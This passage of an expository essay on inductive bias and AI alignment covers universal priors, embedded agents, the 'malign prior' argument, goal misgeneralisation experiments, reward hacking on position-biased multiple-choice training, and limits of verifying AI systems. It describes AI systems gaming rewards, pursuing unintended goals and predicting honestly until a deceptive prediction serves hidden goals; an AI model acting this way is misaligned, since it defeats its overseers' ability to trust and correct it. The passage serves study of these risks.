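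So training on random programs does not by itself explain success on new inputs. The training data will rarely include such an opening, and what the network does after it depends on its own inductive bias. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that this bias matters whenever the data are finite. More encouragingly, Li and Teng also prove that if no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training, the error is at most of order log C + Cη. Developers can therefore limit the error on an important but rare type of task by adding more examples of it to the training data, provided they can identify it in advance.

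### Findings that would count against the claim

The claim that networks resemble a universal prior is testable only if its defenders name the machine and the time limit before the experiment, because every computable predictor approximates some universal prior. One could then choose functions whose programs are equally short on that machine but whose circuits differ greatly in size. If networks needed many more examples to learn the functions with large circuits, their bias would follow circuit size rather than program length. The argument from ciphers already suggests that networks will be unable to learn some functions with short programs.

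If large networks regularly learned functions that random weights would almost never produce, even among weights that fit the same data, that would be evidence against the claim that training preserves the initial bias. This is hard to check directly because it isn't feasible to keep drawing random weights until a large network happens to fit its training set. It would also be evidence against the whole explanation if a network without a strong initial bias towards simplicity generalised just as well on ordinary data. In the closest test so far, Mingard and colleagues gave a network a wider range of initial weights, and it generalised worse.

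## When the learner is part of the world it predicts

A Bayesian learner's regret bound implies accurate predictions only if the problem is realizable, or if some hypothesis in the class predicts as well as the true source would.

Suppose a learner watches a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses: that the probability of heads is 1/3, and that it is 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the learner gives one of its false hypotheses odds of around 2^100 to 1. When the other side of the coin later takes a similar lead, the learner becomes just as certain of the other hypothesis, and it will go on switching forever. Its average log loss is about 1.085 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for a learner that knows the coin is fair.

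Adding the missing hypothesis would solve the problem, but a learner that is part of the world it predicts may have no way to add it.

### A world that contains the learner

Suppose a learner makes each prediction by running 1,000 programs for a million steps each, a billion steps in total. A program that simulates a room with this learner in it has to repeat those billion steps and also simulate the rest of the room. It can't do that within the million-step limit, so it is not one of the 1,000. Raising the time limit does not help, because the learner slows down by the same factor. A shortcut might predict a particular learner without repeating its work, but no general method finds such shortcuts.

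Solomonoff's predictor M has no time limit, but it has the same problem in another form. Its accuracy guarantees concern computable sources, and no computable world can contain M because M is not computable. A device that could look up M's predictions could use Putnam's construction against M. M's predictions would then be worthless, although its regret bound would still hold because no program in its class would do much better.

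Hutter's agent AIXI has this difficulty whenever its environment contains another AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to turn the common criticisms of AIXI as a part of its own world into theorems. They focus on a variant that treats its actions and observations as one sequence drawn from the universal prior, which seems a natural way to put the agent into the world. But the agent chooses its actions by an uncomputable calculation, so in general the class doesn't contain the true source of the combined sequence either.

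### Two agents that predict each other

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player is a program that simulates the other to predict its choice. The first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

With time limits, both programs finish, but at most one can simulate the other in full, because the simulator must be slower than the program it simulates. If the faster program does not randomise, the slower one wins every round.

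In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players learn to predict each other if each one's prior gives positive weight to the other's actual strategy. This condition, called a *grain of truth*, is hard to meet because a player's best response to its beliefs is usually more complicated than any strategy its prior covers. If we add these best responses to the prior, the players have more strategies to consider, and their best responses change again.

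### Reflective oracles

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to stop this regress with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Will this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The programs may toss coins and consult the oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

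That last rule blocks the usual diagonal argument. Take a program that queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no".

1. If its probability of outputting 1 were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "yes", and the program would always output 0.
2. If the probability were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "no", and the program would always output 1.
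3. So the probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers "yes" half the time.

A fixed-point theorem, of the kind economists use to show that games have equilibria, implies that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this construction to solve the grain-of-truth problem for a very large class. The class contains every computable policy and also the Bayesian agents that plan with a prior over the class, so these agents can have one another among their hypotheses. They also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. But having a correct hypothesis does not guarantee that an agent acts well, since a dogmatic prior can still keep it from trying anything new. They showed that agents come close to a *Nash equilibrium* in the long run if they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random according to its posterior weight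 and act on it for a while. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

The theorem assumes that all the agents consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can give different answers. If two players both want to choose the same side of a coin, for example, one oracle may lead them to heads and another to tails.

### Agents that predict their own actions

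*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work. Each hypothesis its agents consider is a *universe*, which describes the agent together with its environment. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and it can treat its actions as evidence about what similar agents will do.

This changes how it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If the copy's choice is held fixed, defecting always earns more points. But if the agent thinks the copy will make the same choice as it does with probability 0.9, cooperating has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Cooperating has the higher expected value whenever the probability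 of a match is above 5/7. This reasoning is called *evidential decision theory*. Its rival, *causal decision theory*, evaluates an action only by what it causes, and recommends defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues first assume a grain of truth and prove that the agents' predictions converge to the true probabilities, even when the other agents are also learning. The agents' behaviour approaches what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. They then use a universal prior and reflective oracles to construct agents that have the grain of truth. With this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents.

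These results make mutual prediction consistent but not computable. Because the equilibrium is subjective, an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can remain wrong, and the outcome may be poor for everyone.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

In *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is correct if the true distribution is anywhere in the set. The learner therefore does not need a hypothesis that describes the whole world.

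For example, suppose every second digit from a source is 1, and a computer much larger than the learner produces the others. No ordinary hypothesis the learner can run predicts every digit correctly. But the set of all distributions in which every second digit is 1 has a short description and contains the true distribution.

The learner judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. Suppose that before each digit it can pay 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if it guesses the digit correctly. It earns 0.4 for certain on every second digit. On the others, a fixed guess loses 0.6 in the worst case and a coin toss loses 0.1 on average, so the learner does not bet on them. In matching pennies, a learner with the hypothesis "my opponent may do anything" tosses a coin. It then wins half the time on average against any opponent that cannot foresee the toss, without having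 to simulate that opponent.

When a learner has several such sets, it gives them prior weights and averages their worst-case values. For suitable classes of sets, the learner's long-run reward provably approaches at least what the best policy chosen with knowledge of the correct set could guarantee. This assumes only that one of the sets contains the truth, which is far weaker than realizability. The guarantee is weaker if the set is large. A set that contains every possible world is always correct, but it guarantees only what the learner could get against a malicious opponent. Somebody still has to choose sets small enough to be useful, and that choice is an inductive bias.

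### Reasoners inside short programs

In 2016 Christiano argued that the universal prior is *malign*: some of the programs that predict our data best might contain reasoners with their own goals, who predict correctly for a long time so that they can mislead us when it matters. The debate has mostly taken place in online essays. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index last edited in February 2026, lists many of them.

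Suppose M receives data from a camera, and people will base an important decision on M's forecast. One program simulates our universe and outputs what the camera records. Another simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants work out what our camera records and write it somewhere in their universe. The program then outputs what they wrote. Both programs fit the data recorded before the decision.

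The argument's first premise is that a short program can describe a universe in which reasoners evolve. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, estimates the length of such a program for Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. Programmers who compete to write short code have expressed its rules in six bytes, of which about four carry real information. Xu allows eight bytes for a starting pattern and two for a rule about which cell to read and when. The total is perhaps 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

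The eight bytes are the weakest part of this estimate. They describe a pattern on an eight-by-eight grid, so at least one of about 18 quintillion patterns would have to lead to intelligent life. Xu's evidence is that a pattern of 10 live cells can grow forever and that, in a variant of the game, a pattern of 12 can copy itself, but neither growth nor copying is close to reasoning. Still, our physics seems to have a fairly short description and has produced beings that reason, so the premise is plausible for some universes even if 16 bytes is too low.

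### Why the inhabitants would interfere

The second premise is that some of these reasoners would want to influence people who use the prior. If they discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that their actions affect the prior's predictions, and that those predictions affect other universes. Few of them need to care, because the simulators' program needs only about 10 more bits if one civilisation in 1,000 tries.

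Influencing other universes takes a lot of computation, however, which the inhabitants could use for things they value in their own universe. Xu replies that the amount needed is roughly fixed while the number of universes they might influence is large, and that some universes have computing power to spare. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the inhabitants value events in universes they will never observe. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, suspects that caring about such events is a philosophical mistake.

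Many groups of simulators with different goals might also cancel one another out, unless one group dominates. That could happen because a universe whose description is 20 bits shorter than a rival's has about a million times the rival's weight. If 100 groups had equal weight, Xu suggests that each could act with 1 per cent probability, adding about seven bits to each group's description. The groups might also reach bargains without communicating, though this would require even more of the inhabitants.

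Another objection, from decision theory, is that simulating users of the prior achieves nothing if they would never give in to simulators. In the comments on Wyeth's essay, one reader developed this idea, and another replied that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory. The agent can't distinguish manipulated beliefs from its other beliefs. The reply is right about M, which only produces probabilities and has no policy of resisting threats. But people who use M can still refuse to rely on it, and Xu points out that if people everywhere did so, simulators would have nobody to influence.

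### How they would find the right prediction

The third premise is that the simulators could reproduce our data and recognise which predictions are important. They would also have to guess which part of their universe the program reads, with no feedback on whether they were right. They may be unable to influence the simplest places to read, such as a cell at the first time step. Christiano answers that the honest program has a similar disadvantage, since a camera on Earth is not a simple place to read either. The simulators can also write their message in many places at once.

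The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, raises a more basic problem. M is uncomputable, so reasoners in a computable universe cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a computable approximation, but a practical approximation would penalise slow programs, including any that simulate whole universes. The reasoners could therefore have much influence only on the exact prior, whose users they cannot simulate.

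The simulators also face a timing problem. To see what an approximation predicts, they must simulate a universe in which someone runs it, and the approximation in turn simulates them. Each level runs more slowly than the one above, so by the time the inner simulation reaches the moment when their message counts, that moment has already passed for them.

A commenter answered that influence does not require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust without building a copy of it. nostalgebraist replied that small errors in such guesses may grow when the system refers to itself. In 2022, Charlie Steiner proposed a partial solution. The simulators can run another universe exactly up to the first use of the prior, because nothing before that moment is uncomputable. This makes the premise credible for the first use, but after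 that the simulators would have to guess.

### Counting the bits

The fourth premise is that the simulators' program may be shorter than the honest one. Xu compares the 16 bytes with the observations M would use to make an important decision, which would contain at least a megabyte of information. But the honest program has to account for the same observations, so only the difference in length between the two programs matters.

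As a rough estimate, assume that each program needs 500 bits to specify our universe. The simulators' program has to specify it too, because its inhabitants must choose which universe to imitate. The honest program must then locate the camera. The observable universe contains about 10^185 of the smallest volumes that physicists usually consider, and it has lasted for about 10^61 of the corresponding time intervals, so specifying the camera's place and time takes about 820 bits. The simulators care only about important predictions. If our universe has 10^24 of them, picking one takes 80 bits.

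| Part of the description | Honest program | Simulators' program |
|---|---|---|
| Our universe | 500 | 500 |
| The simulators' universe and where to read it (Xu's estimate) | 0 | 128 |
| One civilisation in 1,000 tries | 0 | 10 |
| The camera, among all places and times | 820 | 0 |
| The camera's data, among important predictions | 0 | 80 |
| Total bits | 1,320 | 718 |

On these figures, the simulators' program is 602 bits shorter than the honest one and has 2^602 times the weight. But if their universe takes 1,000 bytes to specify, the upper end of Xu's range, their program is 7,270 bits longer. The two programs are the same length when the simulators' universe takes 730 bits, or about 91 bytes.

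An honest program could also use the simulators' shortcut by containing a definition of "important prediction" and picking out the camera's data from the predictions that meet it. If that definition took fewer than 138 bits, this program would be shorter than the simulators' program even with Xu's 16 bytes. Christiano expects a place that inhabitants can deliberately mark to be easier to describe than the abstract property of importance. Nobody has written down either description, so the count shows which quantities matter but does not establish the premise.

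Steiner concluded that the prior is malign but that this is "not a big deal". The simulators' advantage is greatest when only one person in a universe uses the prior for a crucial decision, because the 80 bits then fall to almost zero. If everyone uses it, picking out one user is about as hard as picking out one person, and most of the advantage disappears.

### Hypotheses that ignore where the predictor runs

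Wyeth long rejected the argument on the grounds that M's reasoning is correct. If M gives serious weight to the hypothesis that it is in a simulation, perhaps we should too, and then there is no attack. Conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat, changed Wyeth's mind in April 2025. The universal prior contains no assumption that a predictor is running on a computer in the world it predicts. Under the prior, the data could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust.

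People take for granted that whatever makes predictions about their universe is part of it. In M's class, however, the honest program needs extra bits to specify a sensor attached to a reasoner. The simulators' program needs few of these bits, because simulators would bother to imitate only the data of decision-makers. Wyeth compares the result to an argument for God: it is surprising to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe. Such reasoning has more weight under M than we would give it.

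The number of simulations adds to the advantage. Wyeth quotes an argument by Wei Dai in which a civilisation builds a trillion physical copies of our planet. If each copy's address is as long as the original's, the copies together have a trillion times the original's weight, an advantage of about 40 bits.

However, a simulation that departs from the truth also has to specify when to do so. As with a long run of ones, moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, so Wyeth expects M to learn eventually that it is not in such a simulation. Dai answers that the simulators can stop each simulation after interfering and start another that matches our record so far. The regret bound still applies, and a program that confidently predicts something false loses nearly all its weight, but a single false prediction may be enough to cause harm if it leads to an irreversible decision.

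Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, since the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early and have a lot of computing power. Making the predictor aware of its place in the world might not remove the danger entirely. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes aliens who guess the data a predictor has received and build many copies of the predictor with the same data. They then feed these copies whatever continuation would let the aliens take control if the original predicted it. Even a predictor that knows it runs on a computer would have to consider that it might be one of the copies.

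### The argument without Solomonoff's predictor

In a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy argues that the danger requires a predictor that prefers simple explanations, uses hypotheses that directly describe its own observations, and is intelligent enough to work out which civilisations are likely to run simulations. It does not depend on the details of Solomonoff's theory. Kosoy thinks any powerful system will prefer simple explanations, and that relying on a lack of intelligence is dangerous because this protection fails as systems improve. A robust defence would therefore have to change the hypotheses so that they describe the world rather than one observer's data. Kosoy proposes doing this with a version of infra-Bayesianism.

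David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the universal prior. In his example, a government asks a superintelligent forecaster whether its president will later approve of going to war with aliens or of giving in to them. The forecaster reasons that simulations of such an important moment probably outnumber the real one, and that most simulators would favour the aliens and so would show the president approving of surrender and regretting war. The forecaster honestly predicts what it expects to observe, and the government surrenders in a war it would have won. This version avoids the objection about uncomputability, because the simulators can live in a universe like ours and the forecaster only has to reason about them.

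Matolcsi blames the government for asking about probabilities when it cared about consequences. Suppose there are a million simulations for every real case, but the real decision affects a trillion times as many resources as a simulated one. Weighted by its consequences, the real case counts a million times as much as all the simulations together, so the government should act as if its own case were real. This is a good remedy for a decision-maker whose stated values grow with what is at stake, but the forecaster's probabilities still mislead anyone who uses them without the weighting.

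### Learners with limited computing time

No physical computer can run M, and Matolcsi doubts that the problem matters in the intermediate term. A learner that considers only programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain time keeps a regret bound against every program within those limits, as one commenter on Wyeth's essay points out. A practical time limit also excludes any program that simulates a whole universe until life evolves. The speed prior has a similar effect, because a universe that must run for 2^100 steps before it produces a civilisation loses 100 bits of weight in the simplified version.

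The same limits prevent the learner from simulating our universe exactly, so it has to rely on faster approximations. Another commenter objected that one of these might be an efficient general learner with its own goals. The regret bound does not rule this out, since such a program could predict well until a false prediction served its goals. Xu reports Evan Hubinger's related argument that even a fast program may spend part of its time searching for other programs, and that this search could produce something with goals. Christiano has similarly argued that the implicit prior of neural networks could lead to catastrophic failures.

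These arguments assume much less than the original, with no simulated universes or bargains between civilisations, but they don't explain where the goals come from. In Christiano's argument, evolution in a simple universe produces them. In a bounded learner, the search for good predictors would have to produce a program with goals directly, and that program would have to predict at least as well as rivals that use no computing time on goals. If the learner already used its computing time as efficiently as possible, a program with goals would have no advantage, as a commenter on nostalgebraist's essay concedes. Real learning methods are not that efficient, so the possibility remains open, and the only way to settle it for a particular trained system is to examine that system.

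## What tests and source code reveal about a learned program

People can test a trained system or read its code to find out what it will do in a new situation. For a neural network, the code is the weights and the rules for combining them. Both methods have limits, some of which are mathematically proven.

### Two programs that pass the same tests

Suppose two programs determine whether a year is a leap year. Program A returns yes if the year is divisible by 4. Program B does the same, except that it returns no for years divisible by 100 but not by 400, as the calendar requires. Both programs pass all 199 tests for the years 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is divisible by 400. The next year on which they differ is 2100, which A wrongly classifies as a leap year.

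Testing the year 1900 would have exposed A, but only a tester who suspected the mistake would think to try it. For any finite set of tests, another program could pass them all by running B up to the latest year tested, then giving the opposite answer for every later year. Random tests also miss errors on inputs that their source never produces. A preference for short programs doesn't help here, because A is shorter than B.

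Knowing a program's goal seems more useful than having a list of its past answers, because we can also use the goal to predict how the program will behave in untested situations.

### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could work out what people want from what they do. They assumed that the machine already knows the person's whole *policy*, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. The machine then has to split the policy into a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which captures the person's mistakes and biases in turning a reward function into a policy.

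Many splits give exactly the same policy. Take a chess beginner who wants to win but looks only one move ahead and usually loses.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one move ahead | Winning | Wants to win and plays badly |
| Ignores the reward and makes the observed moves | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and moves out of habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the beginner would make, 0 for any other | Wants to make exactly these moves |
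| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the beginner would make, 0 for any other | Hates exactly these moves and always makes them |
| Looks one move ahead, but for the opposite of its reward | Losing | Wants to lose and is bad at it |

All five rows predict the same move in every position, so watching more games can't distinguish them. But a machine that relied on the last row to work out what the beginner wants would help them lose. Any reward function fits the behaviour if paired with a planner that ignores the reward.

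One might expect a preference for short descriptions to pick out the sensible split. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not, at least in any reasonable programming language. The middle three rows of the table are *degenerate* splits, which simply restate the policy, and they are nearly as short as any split can be:

1. Given any split that fits, a short program recovers the policy by applying the planner to the reward. So no split can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
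2. Given the policy, a short program builds each of the degenerate splits. So none of them is much longer than that description.

For example, suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe and each conversion takes 100 bits. Every split that fits then takes at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate ones take at most 1,000,100. The split in the last row, which reverses both planner and reward, is about as short as the sensible one because reversing both takes only a few bits.

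Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible split is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible split has to specify how far each action falls short of what the person wants, and the policy does not contain that information. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A split must specify how much of each price was due to bias. People disagree about such judgements, and the same person may change their mind when the questions come in a different order.

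The conjecture is plausible for people but doubtful for some programs. The shortest description of a chess program may well be a search method plus a score for winning. If so, the sensible split is also close to the shortest possible description. But the reversed split would be about as short, so we could not use simplicity to tell whether the program's goal is to win or to lose.

Other ways of measuring simplicity do not help much. If the measure also penalizes running time, the degenerate splits still count as simple. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex also fails, because a split can meet that requirement by using one degenerate split in some situations and another in the rest. A programming language that gives the sensible split a one-bit code would solve the problem, but its designer would already need to know which split is sensible.

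### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

Fairly modest assumptions rule out most of these splits. A common one, *noisy rationality*, is that people choose an option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If someone picks tea over coffee 88 times in 100, tea's value is about 2 units higher, since e² and 88/12 are both about 7.4. Under this assumption, a person who wanted nothing would choose at random, and one who hated tea would usually choose coffee. The assumption doesn't rule out a reward for making exactly the observed moves, because a rational agent with that reward would make them. To exclude that reward, one can assume that rewards depend on outcomes rather than actions, and watch the person in varied environments.

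But people are not noisily rational, because their mistakes are often systematic. If the chess beginner keeps losing the queen in the same way, a machine that assumes only random errors will infer that the beginner likes losing it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore look for assumptions between noisy rationality and simplicity alone. They call these *normative*, because no observation of behaviour can establish them, and point out that people must already share some, since people often agree about what others want.

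Evidence from inside the agent can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls rather than folding. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her code could distinguish these explanations, since one version estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are good, while the other estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if they are bad. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and the variables in a brain or a neural network have no labels.

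The theorem matters most for a machine that is supposed to adopt the goal it infers. Someone who had an AI system's complete policy could predict its actions without knowing its goal. But developers never have the complete policy. They only see behaviour in training and testing, and two goals can fit that behaviour equally well yet lead to different actions later.

### When training rewards two goals equally

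*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In the best known, an agent trained on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

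Scores alone can hide this failure, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59 per cent of the altered levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Even "run to the end" was too simple a description, because two parts of the agent's network had learned different substitutes for the coin. One part chose moves and the other estimated future reward. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the reward estimates were highest just before the wall. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that such an agent's internal state does not represent the coin. Inspecting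 the network might therefore have revealed a problem that the training score did not.

The failure was easy to fix once someone had thought of moving the coin. It became much rarer when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) describe a similar experiment on language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train the models on 1,266 of them. Every reward was accurate, but the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A. On 135 new questions with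 the correct answers in random positions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82 to 31 per cent, and its share of A answers rose from 26 to 94 per cent.

Some models could still do the mathematics. One correctly worked out that the answer was 2, which was option D, and then chose A. Another language model classified about 66 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's answers as correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice. A stricter check, which looked for the right number at the end of the reasoning, gave 19 per cent.

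The habit also spread to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The most affected model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 attempts when it was option A and never when it was option B, because it had learned to choose by position rather than to favour violence. After 200 further training steps with the answers shuffled, it still chose killing 70 per cent of the time when that was option A. The larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but the 8-billion-weight Llama model collapsed, so size alone does not protect a model.

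An agent can also learn a bad habit that barely affects its accuracy. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 500 factual questions, which usually need a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need a calculation in Python. They added an irrelevant tag, styled like a web-index label, to every factual question. When they put the tag on school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web for 40.1 per cent of them, against 0.9 per cent without it. Its accuracy was 83.0 per cent with the tag and 84.4 per cent without, so someone checking only the final answers could easily have missed the problem.

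The habit formed only for a tool that the agent had learned to use well. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, but its mathematics hardly improved. Tags suggesting code did not noticeably increase its use of Python on the main set of factual questions. Yang and colleagues largely removed the unnecessary searches by having another language model judge each tool use and penalising those it marked as unnecessary. These penalties supplied information that the original reward had left out, as moving the coin did.

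Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built an extreme case. They first taught a small model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero. Training had selected Alice because she earned more reward, so the model refused questions labelled B even though it had not forgotten the answers.

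The researchers deliberately introduced the ambiguity in all these experiments, and the language-model experiments mostly used models that are small by current standards. The results are good evidence that accurate rewards do not determine what a model learns, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit on training AI systems to be honest. Suppose a system answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, but its developers cannot observe the sun. They can reward only answers that look right given what they do observe. One possible system reports what it believes, and another reports what the developers would conclude. As long as the developers' judgements are correct in training, both systems receive full reward. A training method that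 depends only on behaviour, and has no other preference between equally capable systems, therefore cannot guarantee the honest system, though it may still produce it. Which system is more likely depends on the inductive bias. The theorem does not cover methods that also examine the system's internals.

### Why no program can check every program

Source code determines everything a program will do, so a checker that reads code might avoid the limits of testing, but no checker can settle every question about every program's behaviour. *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, covers properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

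The proof shows that a checker of this kind would solve the halting problem. Let Z be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that Z lacks the property. (If Z has it, use the opposite property, since a checker for one is a checker for the other.) Let S be a program that has the property. To find out whether some program m halts on an input i:

1. Write a program T that, on any input x, first runs m on i, ignores the result, and then runs S on x.
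2. If m halts on i, T gives the same outputs as S and so has the property. If m never halts, T never reaches S. It then behaves like Z and lacks the property.
3. Run the checker on T. Its answer reveals whether m halts on i.

Since no program can decide this for every m and i, the checker cannot exist.

For example, the property might be "never outputs the password". Z has this property because it outputs nothing. If S outputs the password, T is safe exactly when m runs forever, so proving that T is safe can be as hard as an open problem in number theory. As with halting, running T can reveal that it is unsafe but can never show that it is safe.

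In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI. They assume that developers have written a *judge*, a program that correctly labels each output as acceptable or not for a given input. Even then, no program can decide for every possible AI system whether all its outputs are acceptable.

### What Rice's theorem leaves open

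The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. A short proof from the calendar's rules shows that the leap-year program B is correct for every year, including the infinitely many that nobody will test. A checker can also be completely reliable if it may return "don't know". It accepts only programs for which it finds a proof, so it rejects some good ones.

The theorem also does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a command to open a network connection, or about what a program does within a fixed number of steps. One can find out whether a program outputs the password within a million steps on a given input by running it on that input for a million steps.

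Ordinary neural networks are therefore not undecidable in this sense. As Melo and colleagues point out, a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, and if its input has L bits, one can check all 2ᴸ inputs. For 32 bits, that takes about 72 minutes at a million inputs a second. But 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 10^4,505 different texts, so nobody could check a language model this way. Grouping inputs that the network processes in the same way can reduce the work, but for large networks the obstacle is still the amount of computation, not Rice's theorem.

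### Building systems from proven parts

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones afterwards. Their method starts with a finite set of components known to have a desired property and operations that preserve it. Every system built from these has the property too, and there are infinitely many such systems. For example, if a classifier's last step forces every number into the range from 0 to 1, its output stays in that range however the rest of the network was trained.

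The difficult part is finding operations that preserve the property. Two robot commands that each obey a one-metre limit on arm movement can together move the arm two metres. Similarly, an AI system could reveal a password in two harmless-looking halves. The judge would have to consider the whole history, not just the latest output.

Agents add a difficulty because they run a model in a loop that might never end. Melo and colleagues propose that every system should be guaranteed to halt, and say that this makes its other properties decidable. That is true if one fixed limit on running time applies to all inputs, because the system can then read only a limited amount of input and there are finitely many cases to check. Halting eventually on each input is not enough. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program m for n steps, and output a password if m has halted by then.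 It halts on every n, but deciding whether it ever outputs the password requires deciding whether m halts, which no algorithm can do for every m.

A limit enforced by a counter outside the model, which cuts it off after a set number of steps, works whatever the model has learned. Melo and colleagues also suggest subtracting from the system's reward a penalty that grows until stopping is always better than continuing. The penalty guarantees halting only if the system pursues the reward its developers wrote down, and the experiments on goal misgeneralisation give reason to doubt that it does.

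Even with a fixed limit, checking every case may take too long. An agent that receives 1,000 bits at each of 100 steps can face 2^100,000 different histories. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number of possible states to about 2^80. Checking that many would take about 38 million years at a billion states a second, but only two weeks at 10^18 a second.

Their most practical proposal avoids exhaustive checking by running the judge on each output as the system produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead gives a fixed alternative that the judge is known to accept. The judge therefore accepts every output the system gives, even if the underlying model is badly trained or hostile. The method works only if the model and the judge always finish running and the alternative is acceptable in every situation. A chatbot can decline to answer, but it is less clear what the controller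 of a car on a motorway should do.

The guarantee is strongest where people can state the requirement exactly, such as a maximum motor speed or a spending limit. For a requirement such as "causes no harm", Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. Developers would probably have to train the judge on examples, as companies already do with filters that block harmful outputs. A learned judge may pass all its tests for the wrong reason, as program A did, and a filter that relies on it would then let through whatever it wrongly accepts.

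## Imitation and reward in unprecedented situations

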